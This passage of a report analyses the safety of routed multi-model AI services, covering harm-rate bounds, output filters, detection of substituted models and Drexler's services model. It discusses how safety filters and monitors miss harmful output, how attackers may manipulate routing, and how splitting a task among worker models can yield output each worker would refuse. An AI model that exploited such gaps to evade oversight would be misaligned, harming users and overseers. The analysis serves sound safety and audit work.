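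The limit also becomes less useful as the pool grows. If a pool had 43 models, as Microsoft's catalogue does, and each failed independently on 1% of harmful requests, at least one model would fail on 35% of those requests. Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the bank would have to measure it.

A worst-case promise also requires a fixed list of models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can name up to three fallback models, for example ones they have already tested. If they choose the default, Anthropic selects the fallback model by subject and can change its recommendations. It does not publish the routing for each model. The bank's requests could then go to a model it has never tested, even if the bank changes nothing.

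### An average rate on a fixed test

The bank could instead send 1,000 harmful requests through the complete service and count the harmful answers. This measures $H$ directly, including the effects of the router and the filters, but only for requests like those in the test.

Suppose 95% of the test requests go to a large model with a harm rate of 0.5% and the rest to a small one with a rate of 10%. The system's rate is about 1%. If harmful requests later become shorter and half of them go to the small model, the rate rises to about 5%, although neither model has changed. The bank could cause the same shift by giving more weight to price in its router's objective, and a supplier could cause it by cutting prices. Any change to the router's cost settings therefore has to include a safety test.

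New kinds of misuse are harder to prepare for. In *False Floors*, the model that looked safest in advance did 11 percentage points worse than the model that turned out to be best when the requests were of an unfamiliar kind, but only 3 points worse when they were of a familiar kind. An average from last year's test can be just as misleading about current misuse.

### One filter for every answer

A filter that checks every answer before the customer sees it can limit harm regardless of the router's choices. If the filter misses a share $m_i$ of model $i$'s harmful answers, the rate becomes

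$$H = \sum_i w_i h_i m_i.$$

If a filter misses at most 10% of the harmful answers from any model, the system's rate of harmful answers cannot exceed 10%. Such a filter would have reduced the three rates in the Kassem experiment to at most 9.6%, 9.2% and 5.2%. The router would still affect the rate, but much less.

This promise depends on testing the filter with every model's answers. A filter that detects the small model's crude instructions may miss the same instructions in the large model's careful prose. The filter must also cover every path through the service. Because Anthropic's filters differ between models, a bank that relies on them does not have a single filter common to all the models.

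A filter can itself be a routed system. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a router that sends suspicious inputs to specialist safety models, for subjects such as cyberattacks, and lets inputs it classifies as clean bypass all of them. Suppose this router classifies 10% of harmful inputs as clean and the specialists miss 2% of the rest. The whole filter then misses 11.8%, and better specialists could not bring this below 10%. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) mentions another design, SafeRoute, which calls the larger of two safety models only for difficult inputs. To state one miss rate for a routed filter, the bank would have to add up the contributions of the filter's parts, as it does for the service.

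### A statistical bound

The error bounds for cascades described earlier extend to services with several models. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a total error budget among the stages of a cascade. Each stage's contribution to the total error is the share of all requests it accepts multiplied by its error rate on those requests. For example, a stage that accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets two of them wrong has an error rate of 20% but contributes 2 percentage points to the total. The operator fixes the thresholds, then tests every stage on fresh data and uses the cascade only if every stage passes.

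This method counts wrong answers, but an operator could count harmful ones instead. The reported guarantee is weak. Sun and colleagues' three-model cascade passed its tests with an error limit that allowed 45% of all requests to end in an accepted wrong answer. The limit also excludes requests that no stage accepts, even though the cascade still returns its most confident answer to them, which may be wrong.

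Like the earlier bounds, this one assumes that the traffic does not change. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) derives how much a change can weaken a bound of this kind. If $\alpha$ is the promised limit, $P$ the old distribution of requests and $Q$ the new one, then

$$\text{expected risk on new traffic} \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If a new kind of request replaces 10% of the traffic, the distance can be as large as 0.1, in which case a promised limit of 1% rises to 11%. Even on unchanged traffic, the limit holds only on average over many possible sets of test data, so a bank with an unlucky set could exceed it.

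*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) measured how often such limits fail. When the test data came from a later period or a different source document, fixed thresholds broke the limit in 15 of 25 configurations, while a method that continually adjusted the threshold broke it in only one. On a different dataset, however, both methods broke the original limit in 14 of 16 runs, partly because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases. Adjusting the threshold also requires knowing which answers were bad, and people who get the harmful help they wanted are unlikely to report it.

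People can also deliberately manipulate routing decisions, as *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns. Harmful traffic can therefore change in response to the safeguards, so a bound that assumes unchanged traffic is least reliable against determined attackers.

### Conversations and agents

The formula becomes harder to apply when the model changes during a conversation, because the new model continues from text that another model wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) at the bank NatWest tested how this affects ordinary performance. They had one of nine models write the earlier replies and another write the last. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three messages, GPT-5-nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than after its own. Claude Haiku 4.5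 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs.

A model can also pick up the habits of the model it replaces. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between sessions of longer tasks. On shopping tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model normally mentioned verification more often than a 4-billion-parameter one, but when it was given the smaller model's history, it mentioned verification almost as rarely. Replacing the history with a summary weakened the effect.

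Neither team measured refusals, so it is unknown whether a careful model becomes more permissive when it takes over a conversation from a permissive one. If it does, $h_i$ depends on which model wrote the earlier messages, and tests that start with an empty conversation will give the wrong rate. A pool of 43 models has 1,806 ordered pairs to test. Khraishi and colleagues offer a possible shortcut by describing each model with two numbers, its influence on later models and its sensitivity to earlier ones, which together explained about 70% of the variation in performance.

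Agents add another problem because they make many calls for one task. If each of 50 calls has an independent 0.5% chance of a harmful failure, the chance of at least one is 22%. The calls may also go to different models. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells automated code review, quotes Anthropic's warning that when one of several cooperating agents triggers a fallback, only that agent moves to Opus. A record that names one model for the whole session would then be wrong.

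### What customers and auditors need to see

To check any of these promises, a customer needs to know which model wrote each reply. Anthropic's responses to developers name that model, mark every point where one model took over from another, and list each attempt. But after a fallback, Anthropic's servers can send later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies have no takeover mark, because no model declined them. A developer who counts only the marks will underestimate how many replies Opus, the fallback model, wrote.

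Missing labels can also spoil safety tests and benchmarks. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches from Fable to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each result. *Securing Agentic AI* notes that current monitoring frameworks for agents do not record routing decisions.

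Safety tests should cover the complete service, including its instructions and tools. Hyrax describes a report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable's classifier triggered a switch to another model after a plain "hello" in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was responding to the names of connected tools, one of which mentioned the global burden of disease. A test that sent only the user's message would have missed this switch. UK AISI's testing software can run a model with up to three fallback models, so testers can measure the whole chain.

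An auditor should get the shares $w_i$ and the harm rates $h_i$ separately for each main kind of harmful request. If the router's settings change, the auditor can then estimate the new overall harm rate from the new shares, provided each model still gets similar requests. Customers also need advance notice when the operator changes a model, a filter or the router. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations on a new model before switching to it, which would also give the bank time to find changes in refusals.

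### Detecting a substituted model

A label is useful only if it is accurate, so *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats auditing as a statistical test of whether a provider's answers come from the same distribution as the advertised model's. Text alone is often not enough for this test. Classifiers used to distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Token probabilities are stronger evidence where a provider reveals them. Special hardware could prove which model ran, if providers agreed to use it.

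Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three such services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its style of answering. In a trial with known models, this test raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Resold models scored as less harmful than the official ones in some cases and more harmful in others. On one jailbreak test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, while on another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. A safety test of an official model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the resold version is.

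A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write, after allowing for harmless differences in configuration. With 200 requests, it detected substitution of 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. But in one setting it never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, so a silent version change could go unnoticed. The method requires a copy of the advertised model, so it does not work for Claude or GPT.

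A substituted model is harder to detect in a long conversation because models imitate the earlier replies. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a classifier recognised Haiku substituted for Sonnet 87% of the time in Haiku's own conversations, but only 54% of the time after Sonnet had written the first four replies. Tests with special questions still caught the substitutes, but also wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations.

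Tian sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the answers by how typical it is of that model. With four official answers, a genuine reply would come last one time in five, so a single reply is weak evidence. Four last places in a row would happen by chance only once in 625 cases. With four replies per conversation, the method detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. The official answers cost about 45 cents per conversation for Sonnet.

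All these tests compare answers with those of one advertised model. Microsoft's router has no single model to compare against, since any of its models may legitimately answer. An auditor could test whether each reply came from the model named on its label, but this wouldn't show that the router made a safe choice.

### System cards and European rules

The harm rates quoted earlier from system cards each describe one model, sometimes with its filters, and it can be unclear what counts as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* notes that Mythos lacks Fable's safety classifiers. A test of Fable therefore measures the model together with its filters, and a test with fallback switched on also measures Opus. No supplier's card can cover a bank's combination of models from several companies.

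The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model's provider must document the model and how it was developed, and tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the provider of a system may be a different company with its own duties. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in certain cases. Building a router presumably does not make the bank a model provider, because a router does not modify the models it calls.

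The bank may still have duties for the service as a system, and these depend largely on what the service does. Its suppliers' documents may help it estimate each model's harm rate, but they cannot contain the shares $w_i$, which depend on the bank's own router and customers.

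## Whether routed deployments amount to an ecosystem of specialised services

The bank's help desk, with its router, general models, speech model and filters, resembles the collection of services that Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that many task-focused services could together provide the same abilities as a single very advanced AI agent, and would be easier to build and control. Most studies of very advanced AI at that time described such an agent, which pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

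### The services model

A service in Drexler's sense performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Broad services coordinate narrower ones, so a service can use some services and be used by others. General intelligence is then the ability of the whole pool to provide whatever people ask for, including the development of new services, without any single service needing to do everything.

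The argument for specialised services comes from the division of labour. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time because little of what one learns depends on what the others know, and their manager needs only a fraction of their knowledge. Drexler expected the same to hold for machines. A single system that did all these jobs would have to reproduce the divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

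Drexler cited a 2017 mixture-of-experts translation model, whose experts had specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning, as evidence that networks divide labour spontaneously. The later studies described above found that whole experts hardly divide the work by subject. The example therefore gives little reason to expect a network to split into specialists in fields such as chemistry and accounting.

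Drexler also sketched how a request could find the right service. A system would represent the task as a list of numbers $t$ and each service as a list $k_j$, and choose the service with the highest similarity:

$$\frac{t \cdot k_j}{\lVert t\rVert \, \lVert k_j\rVert}.$$

In an ecosystem of specialised services, each service would cover part of the space of possible tasks, and broader services would cover larger parts. If no service covered a task, a development service would build something to handle it. The routers described earlier that look up similar past requests work in much the same way, and *RouteNLP* even fills gaps by retraining its cheaper models. The mechanism for matching tasks to services therefore exists, but it works equally well whether each service handles a narrow set of tasks or nearly all of them.

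A system with a narrow task may still need broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, may need to know chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, and Drexler saw no danger in that as long as it only translates. The distinction between narrow tasks and narrow knowledge became important once language models arrived.

### One general model behind many services

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the services model and judged that it still fitted, although the technology had developed very differently than expected. Drexler had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Drexler argued that this generality makes specialising easier, because a developer can turn a general model into a translator or a medical assistant with a prompt or some fine-tuning.

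Drexler conceded that language models had considerably weakened the report's argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a set of services. The revision also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any use of AI fits the description if one general model in ten roles counts as ten services.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, thought the original picture had missed something more basic. As Barnett read it, companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task and automate the economy gradually, starting with the cheapest tasks. Barnett compared two imaginary worlds. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion to build, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For $n$ tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are

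$$1{,}000\,n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 999 + n.$$

| Tasks automated | A separate model for each | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same with a general model as with a specialised one, but with a general model the second task costs a thousandth as much. Automation would then spread quickly across many tasks instead of advancing one task at a time. Few companies can afford the initial cost, so most services would also be built on a handful of base models.

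Barnett made up the numbers as an illustration, and he acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended the picture he was arguing against. In fact, Drexler had suggested in 2019 that developers could fine-tune an existing network that already did a similar task. Their disagreement is about how much different tasks have in common. The chemist's training is useless to the accountant in Drexler's chemical company, but a language model uses the same knowledge of language and the same reasoning for both jobs, and most of the money goes into acquiring these.

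Barnett still expected specialisation, because a general model costs more to run. After adapting a model to a task, a company would compress it as far as the task allowed. A translation model could probably be small, whereas a model that ran a company might need as much general ability as possible. The NVIDIA team's case for small models in agents relies partly on the same saving, but cheap general models such as Haiku have reduced that saving, as the earlier break-even calculation showed.

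### Telling a specialty from a price difference

A pool of Haiku, Sonnet and Fable is weak evidence for Drexler's original picture, because the bank would send every request to Fable if Fable were free and instant. Models that specialised in different tasks would be stronger evidence, especially if they came from independent makers and had limited competence, so that the translation service could not also plan a marketing campaign.

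Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a confidence threshold works well when the second model in a cascade is uniformly better, but can fail when it is a specialist. This suggests a way to look for specialties. The bank could run two models on requests with known answers and compare two cascades that escalate equally often. One would decide when to escalate using only the first model's confidence, and the other using a record of where each model tends to be right. If the cascade using the record did much better, the models would probably differ in more than general quality.

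This test can mislead in both directions. Confidence also failed for two general models in the earlier experiments with random labels and rare classes, but it can work perfectly with an extreme specialist. If the small model is unsure about every sum and nothing else, routing by its confidence will correctly send all arithmetic to a calculator. The test also compares only two models at a time, and the experiments behind it used image classifiers, whose answers are much easier to score than a help desk's replies. It is best used as a reason to examine which requests each model handles better.

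### What customers choose

The largest public record of how people use many models comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Customers chose the models themselves, so the data reflect their preferences rather than a router's decisions.

Among models with openly available weights, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share over the year to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. If specialised services usually run on small models, this trend is evidence against an ecosystem of such services. But Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines. OpenRouter has no record of that use, so total use of small models may have grown.

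Mozilla.ai made the same objection in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. It thinks small models are very probably in wide use on private computers for jobs such as translation, summaries and local data processing. This is plausible, but the reply contains no usage figures and promotes Mozilla.ai's own product for tracking such use. Neither side has measured use on private computers, which is the part of the market that matters most here.

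Counting tokens also understates the role of small models. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens. Suppose a small model handles 90% of a company's requests, at 500 tokens each, while a large model handles the other 10%, at 20,000 each. The small model then accounts for only 18% of the tokens. A specialist that sorts short messages could therefore handle most of a service's requests but only a small share of its tokens.

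The differences in use between makers look like stronger evidence of specialisation. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. Google's models had a broader mix of uses, with coding at about 18% by late 2025.

These differences may not reflect ability. xAI's models were used overwhelmingly for programming until the company gave one away through some consumer apps, after which their uses broadened within weeks. Science fell from more than half of the use of OpenAI's models to under 15% during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models attract role-play partly because their content filters are often less strict, so some of the differences in use may come from what models refuse. The categories are also rough, since they come from software that labelled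 about 0.25% of requests.

There are a few figures on what routers choose. 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenRouter's Auto Router picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time. Users set their preferred balance of cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. This looks like a choice between cost tiers, although the article does not give the source of the figures or say where the other 57% of requests went. It also describes a router from the coding company Cognition, which hands simpler tasks to a "sidekick" agent and matched Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark at 35% lower cost. Cognition's router assigns tasks to the sidekick by how easy they are, so the sidekick is also mainly a cost tier.

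### Mathematics to one maker, chemistry to another

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI, describes the clearest published case of routing by specialty. Sakana trained two language models, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, to manage a pool of other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu picks one model from the pool at each turn. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns a model to each step, and selects which earlier results that model receives.

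To train Fugu, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on questions with known answers. If worker $j$ had an average score of $\bar r_j$, Fugu learned to choose it with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\bar r_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar r_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and $\tau = 0.1$, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. A worker that is nearly as good as the best therefore remains a reasonable choice, unlike with labels that name a single winner. Sakana AI then adjusted Fugu on complete programming tasks, keeping the variants that finished more of them.

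The choice of worker differs by subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, Fugu-Ultra used the three workers about equally overall, but sent most mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Fugu mostly used GPT-5.5 and called Claude at difficult points in debugging.

The published scores can be used to estimate how much these specialties matter. No worker was best on all 11 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 led on four, Claude and Gemini led on three each, and GPT-5.5 and Claude tied for first on the other. The table gives simple averages over all 11.

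| System | Average score | Benchmarks where it beat every worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Best worker for each benchmark, chosen in hindsight | 72.8 | – |
| Fugu | 71.9 | 7 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 74.4 | 7 |

The workers' specialties are real but mostly small, and choosing the best worker for each benchmark would have added only 2.3 points to GPT-5.5's average. The main exception is SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where Claude scored 69.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6. Fugu scored 59.0, so it did not exploit even this difference. Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7, but it could make several model calls while each worker answered alone, so some of its lead may come from extra attempts and checking. The workers' scores were mostly reported by their makers and may not reflect identical test conditions.

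The advantage was even smaller in a longer experiment, in which each system repeatedly tried to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the same system.

Sakana AI's system therefore has two of the features that would support Drexler's picture, independent makers and task specialties, but it lacks bounded competence. Each worker is a general model that can attempt all 11 benchmarks and usually scores within a few points of the best. The specialties in CodeRouterBench also belonged to general models. Sakana AI may move closer to Drexler's picture, as it plans to add NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to the pool and speaks of coordinating "many open, specialized models".

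### A proposal for societies of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the specialists that current pools lack. Each would be a small model that surpasses people in one field, which the paper calls *domain-specific superintelligence*. Developers would first write down the structure of a field, for example as a *knowledge graph*, which records facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. They would then generate training exercises from these links, starting with simple facts and moving to problems that combine several. A coordinating model would split a user's question among the right specialists and combine their replies.

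The motive is partly energy, since large reasoning models use a great deal of computation on every request, while a small specialist could run on a phone. Belova and colleagues also argue that general models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out rigorous abstractions, and that other fields need similar foundations before models can do the same there. They cite as precedents narrow scientific systems that outperformed general ones in their own fields.

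The proposal resembles Drexler's 2019 model, but it is a research programme, not evidence that services already work this way. Its assessment of general models also looks too pessimistic. The three workers in Sakana AI's pool scored between 92% and 94% on graduate-level questions in the natural sciences, although the multiple-choice format can reward guessing. Training on a subject does not reliably produce a specialist, as the medical version of Llama showed. That model did not learn from a knowledge graph, so the method that Belova and colleagues propose might do better.

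### Are the services modular?

Drexler's picture combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The claim that services are *modular*, made of parts that an operator can replace separately, has the most support. Gateways let the bank change models without rewriting its app. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's launch announcement, describes Fugu's worker models as fully swappable, and users can exclude particular ones. The company presents this as protection against losing a supplier, after export controls restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

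Common standards also make it easier to combine parts from different makers. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two of them, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and data and the Agent-to-Agent protocol for delegating work. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a manager agent calls a worker agent like any other tool and the worker cannot distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

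The best argument against modularity is that replaceable parts still affect one another. In the NatWest experiments, a model's performance sometimes depended on which model had written the earlier replies. The bank can therefore swap a model in minutes, but it then has to repeat its tests and readjust its thresholds. Sakana AI met a similar problem with Fugu-Ultra. When workers could see everything their predecessors had done, they merely followed the first one's direction. Sakana AI therefore hides each worker's actions from the others unless the plan allows access.

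Modularity is also not inevitable. ChatGPT's move to a hybrid model merged parts that had been separate, which suggests that developers will combine parts again when one model can do both jobs well. Drexler had predicted in 2023 that the best general language systems would use several models even for work with text, and ChatGPT's router seemed to confirm this before the merger.

### Are the parts specialised?

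Specialised parts, such as speech models, rerankers and safety classifiers, are common at the edges of a service. Where traffic is heavy and the task is stable, the lower running costs Barnett mentioned give companies a lasting reason to build them.

The evidence favours general models for the middle of the service, where a model interprets the request and writes the answer. Most routers choose among models that could all attempt the task. At Dialpad, one model trained on all the customer-support tasks did nearly as well as separate specialists. Many "specialised agents" are also general models in different roles. *Orchestral AI* distinguishes a code-reviewing agent from a literature-search agent by their prompts and tools, so the same model could be used for both. This is consistent with Drexler's revised account, but equally consistent with a single dominant model.

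Shared base models further weaken the case for calling these deployments an ecosystem of specialised services. DeepSeek's distilled models and the hobbyist model in OpenRouter's sample code, for instance, were all built from other companies' base models. A catalogue that lists dozens of models may therefore contain far fewer that were developed independently. Barnett expected this kind of market, in which services differ on the surface but depend on a few expensive base models.

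Some systems also have a clear hierarchy. In the home-automation test, for example, the local models depended on a large hosted model for planning. A general agent that calls smaller models as tools can look like an ecosystem of services in a diagram, even if it could do their jobs itself and uses them only to save money. Removing the small models from such a system would make it cost more to run without reducing what it can do, whereas removing the general agent would leave nothing to plan the work.

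### Is the whole safer than one agent?

Drexler gives several reasons why a set of services should be easier to control than a single self-modifying agent. Developers can test each part separately and reuse parts that have proved reliable. They can limit what information a part receives, how long the part keeps it and how much computation the part may use. Independent systems can criticise one another's proposals. A service that performs a short, bounded task does not need the long-term goals that would make an agent dangerous.

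Some of these measures already exist. Fugu-Ultra restricts what each worker can see, though it does this to improve answers, not for safety. The bank's output filter checks replies written by other models. However, the benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is from the first. Suppose two models each miss 5% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If they share a base model, and a flaw in it makes both miss the same 4%, the second check reduces the share of plans missed only from 5% to about 4%. Barnett noted that flaws in a shared base model could spread through the economy, but also that a few large developers might be easier to oversee than thousands of small ones.

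Splitting a task among models can create a risk that testing each model separately would not reveal. A worker model that receives only its own subtask may have too little context to detect that the whole plan is harmful. Each worker might correctly classify its subtask as harmless, and the manager model could still combine the results into something that every worker would have refused to produce.

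Drexler warned in the 2019 report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that good AI-development services would make dangerous agents easier to build. In 2023 Drexler added that the most versatile services would interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models, and so come to work much like general agents, but still expected them to be easier to monitor and correct because of how people would build them.

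That advantage depends on whether anyone can see inside the system. Fugu delegates and checks work internally and appears to the customer's software as one model. An operator that treats it as one model loses much of the transparency that Drexler hoped to gain from separate parts. Fugu-Ultra's workers can also take an unlimited number of actions on the user's computer systems, whereas Drexler's original model described short, bounded tasks.

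The 11 benchmarks in Sakana AI's comparison measure ability, not safety. To test Drexler's safety claim, researchers would have to give a pool of services and a single agent of similar ability the same tasks, tools and permissions, then count the harmful actions of each. They would also have to run the test once with workers from a single model family and once with workers from several, to separate any advantage of dividing the work from that of using models with different flaws.
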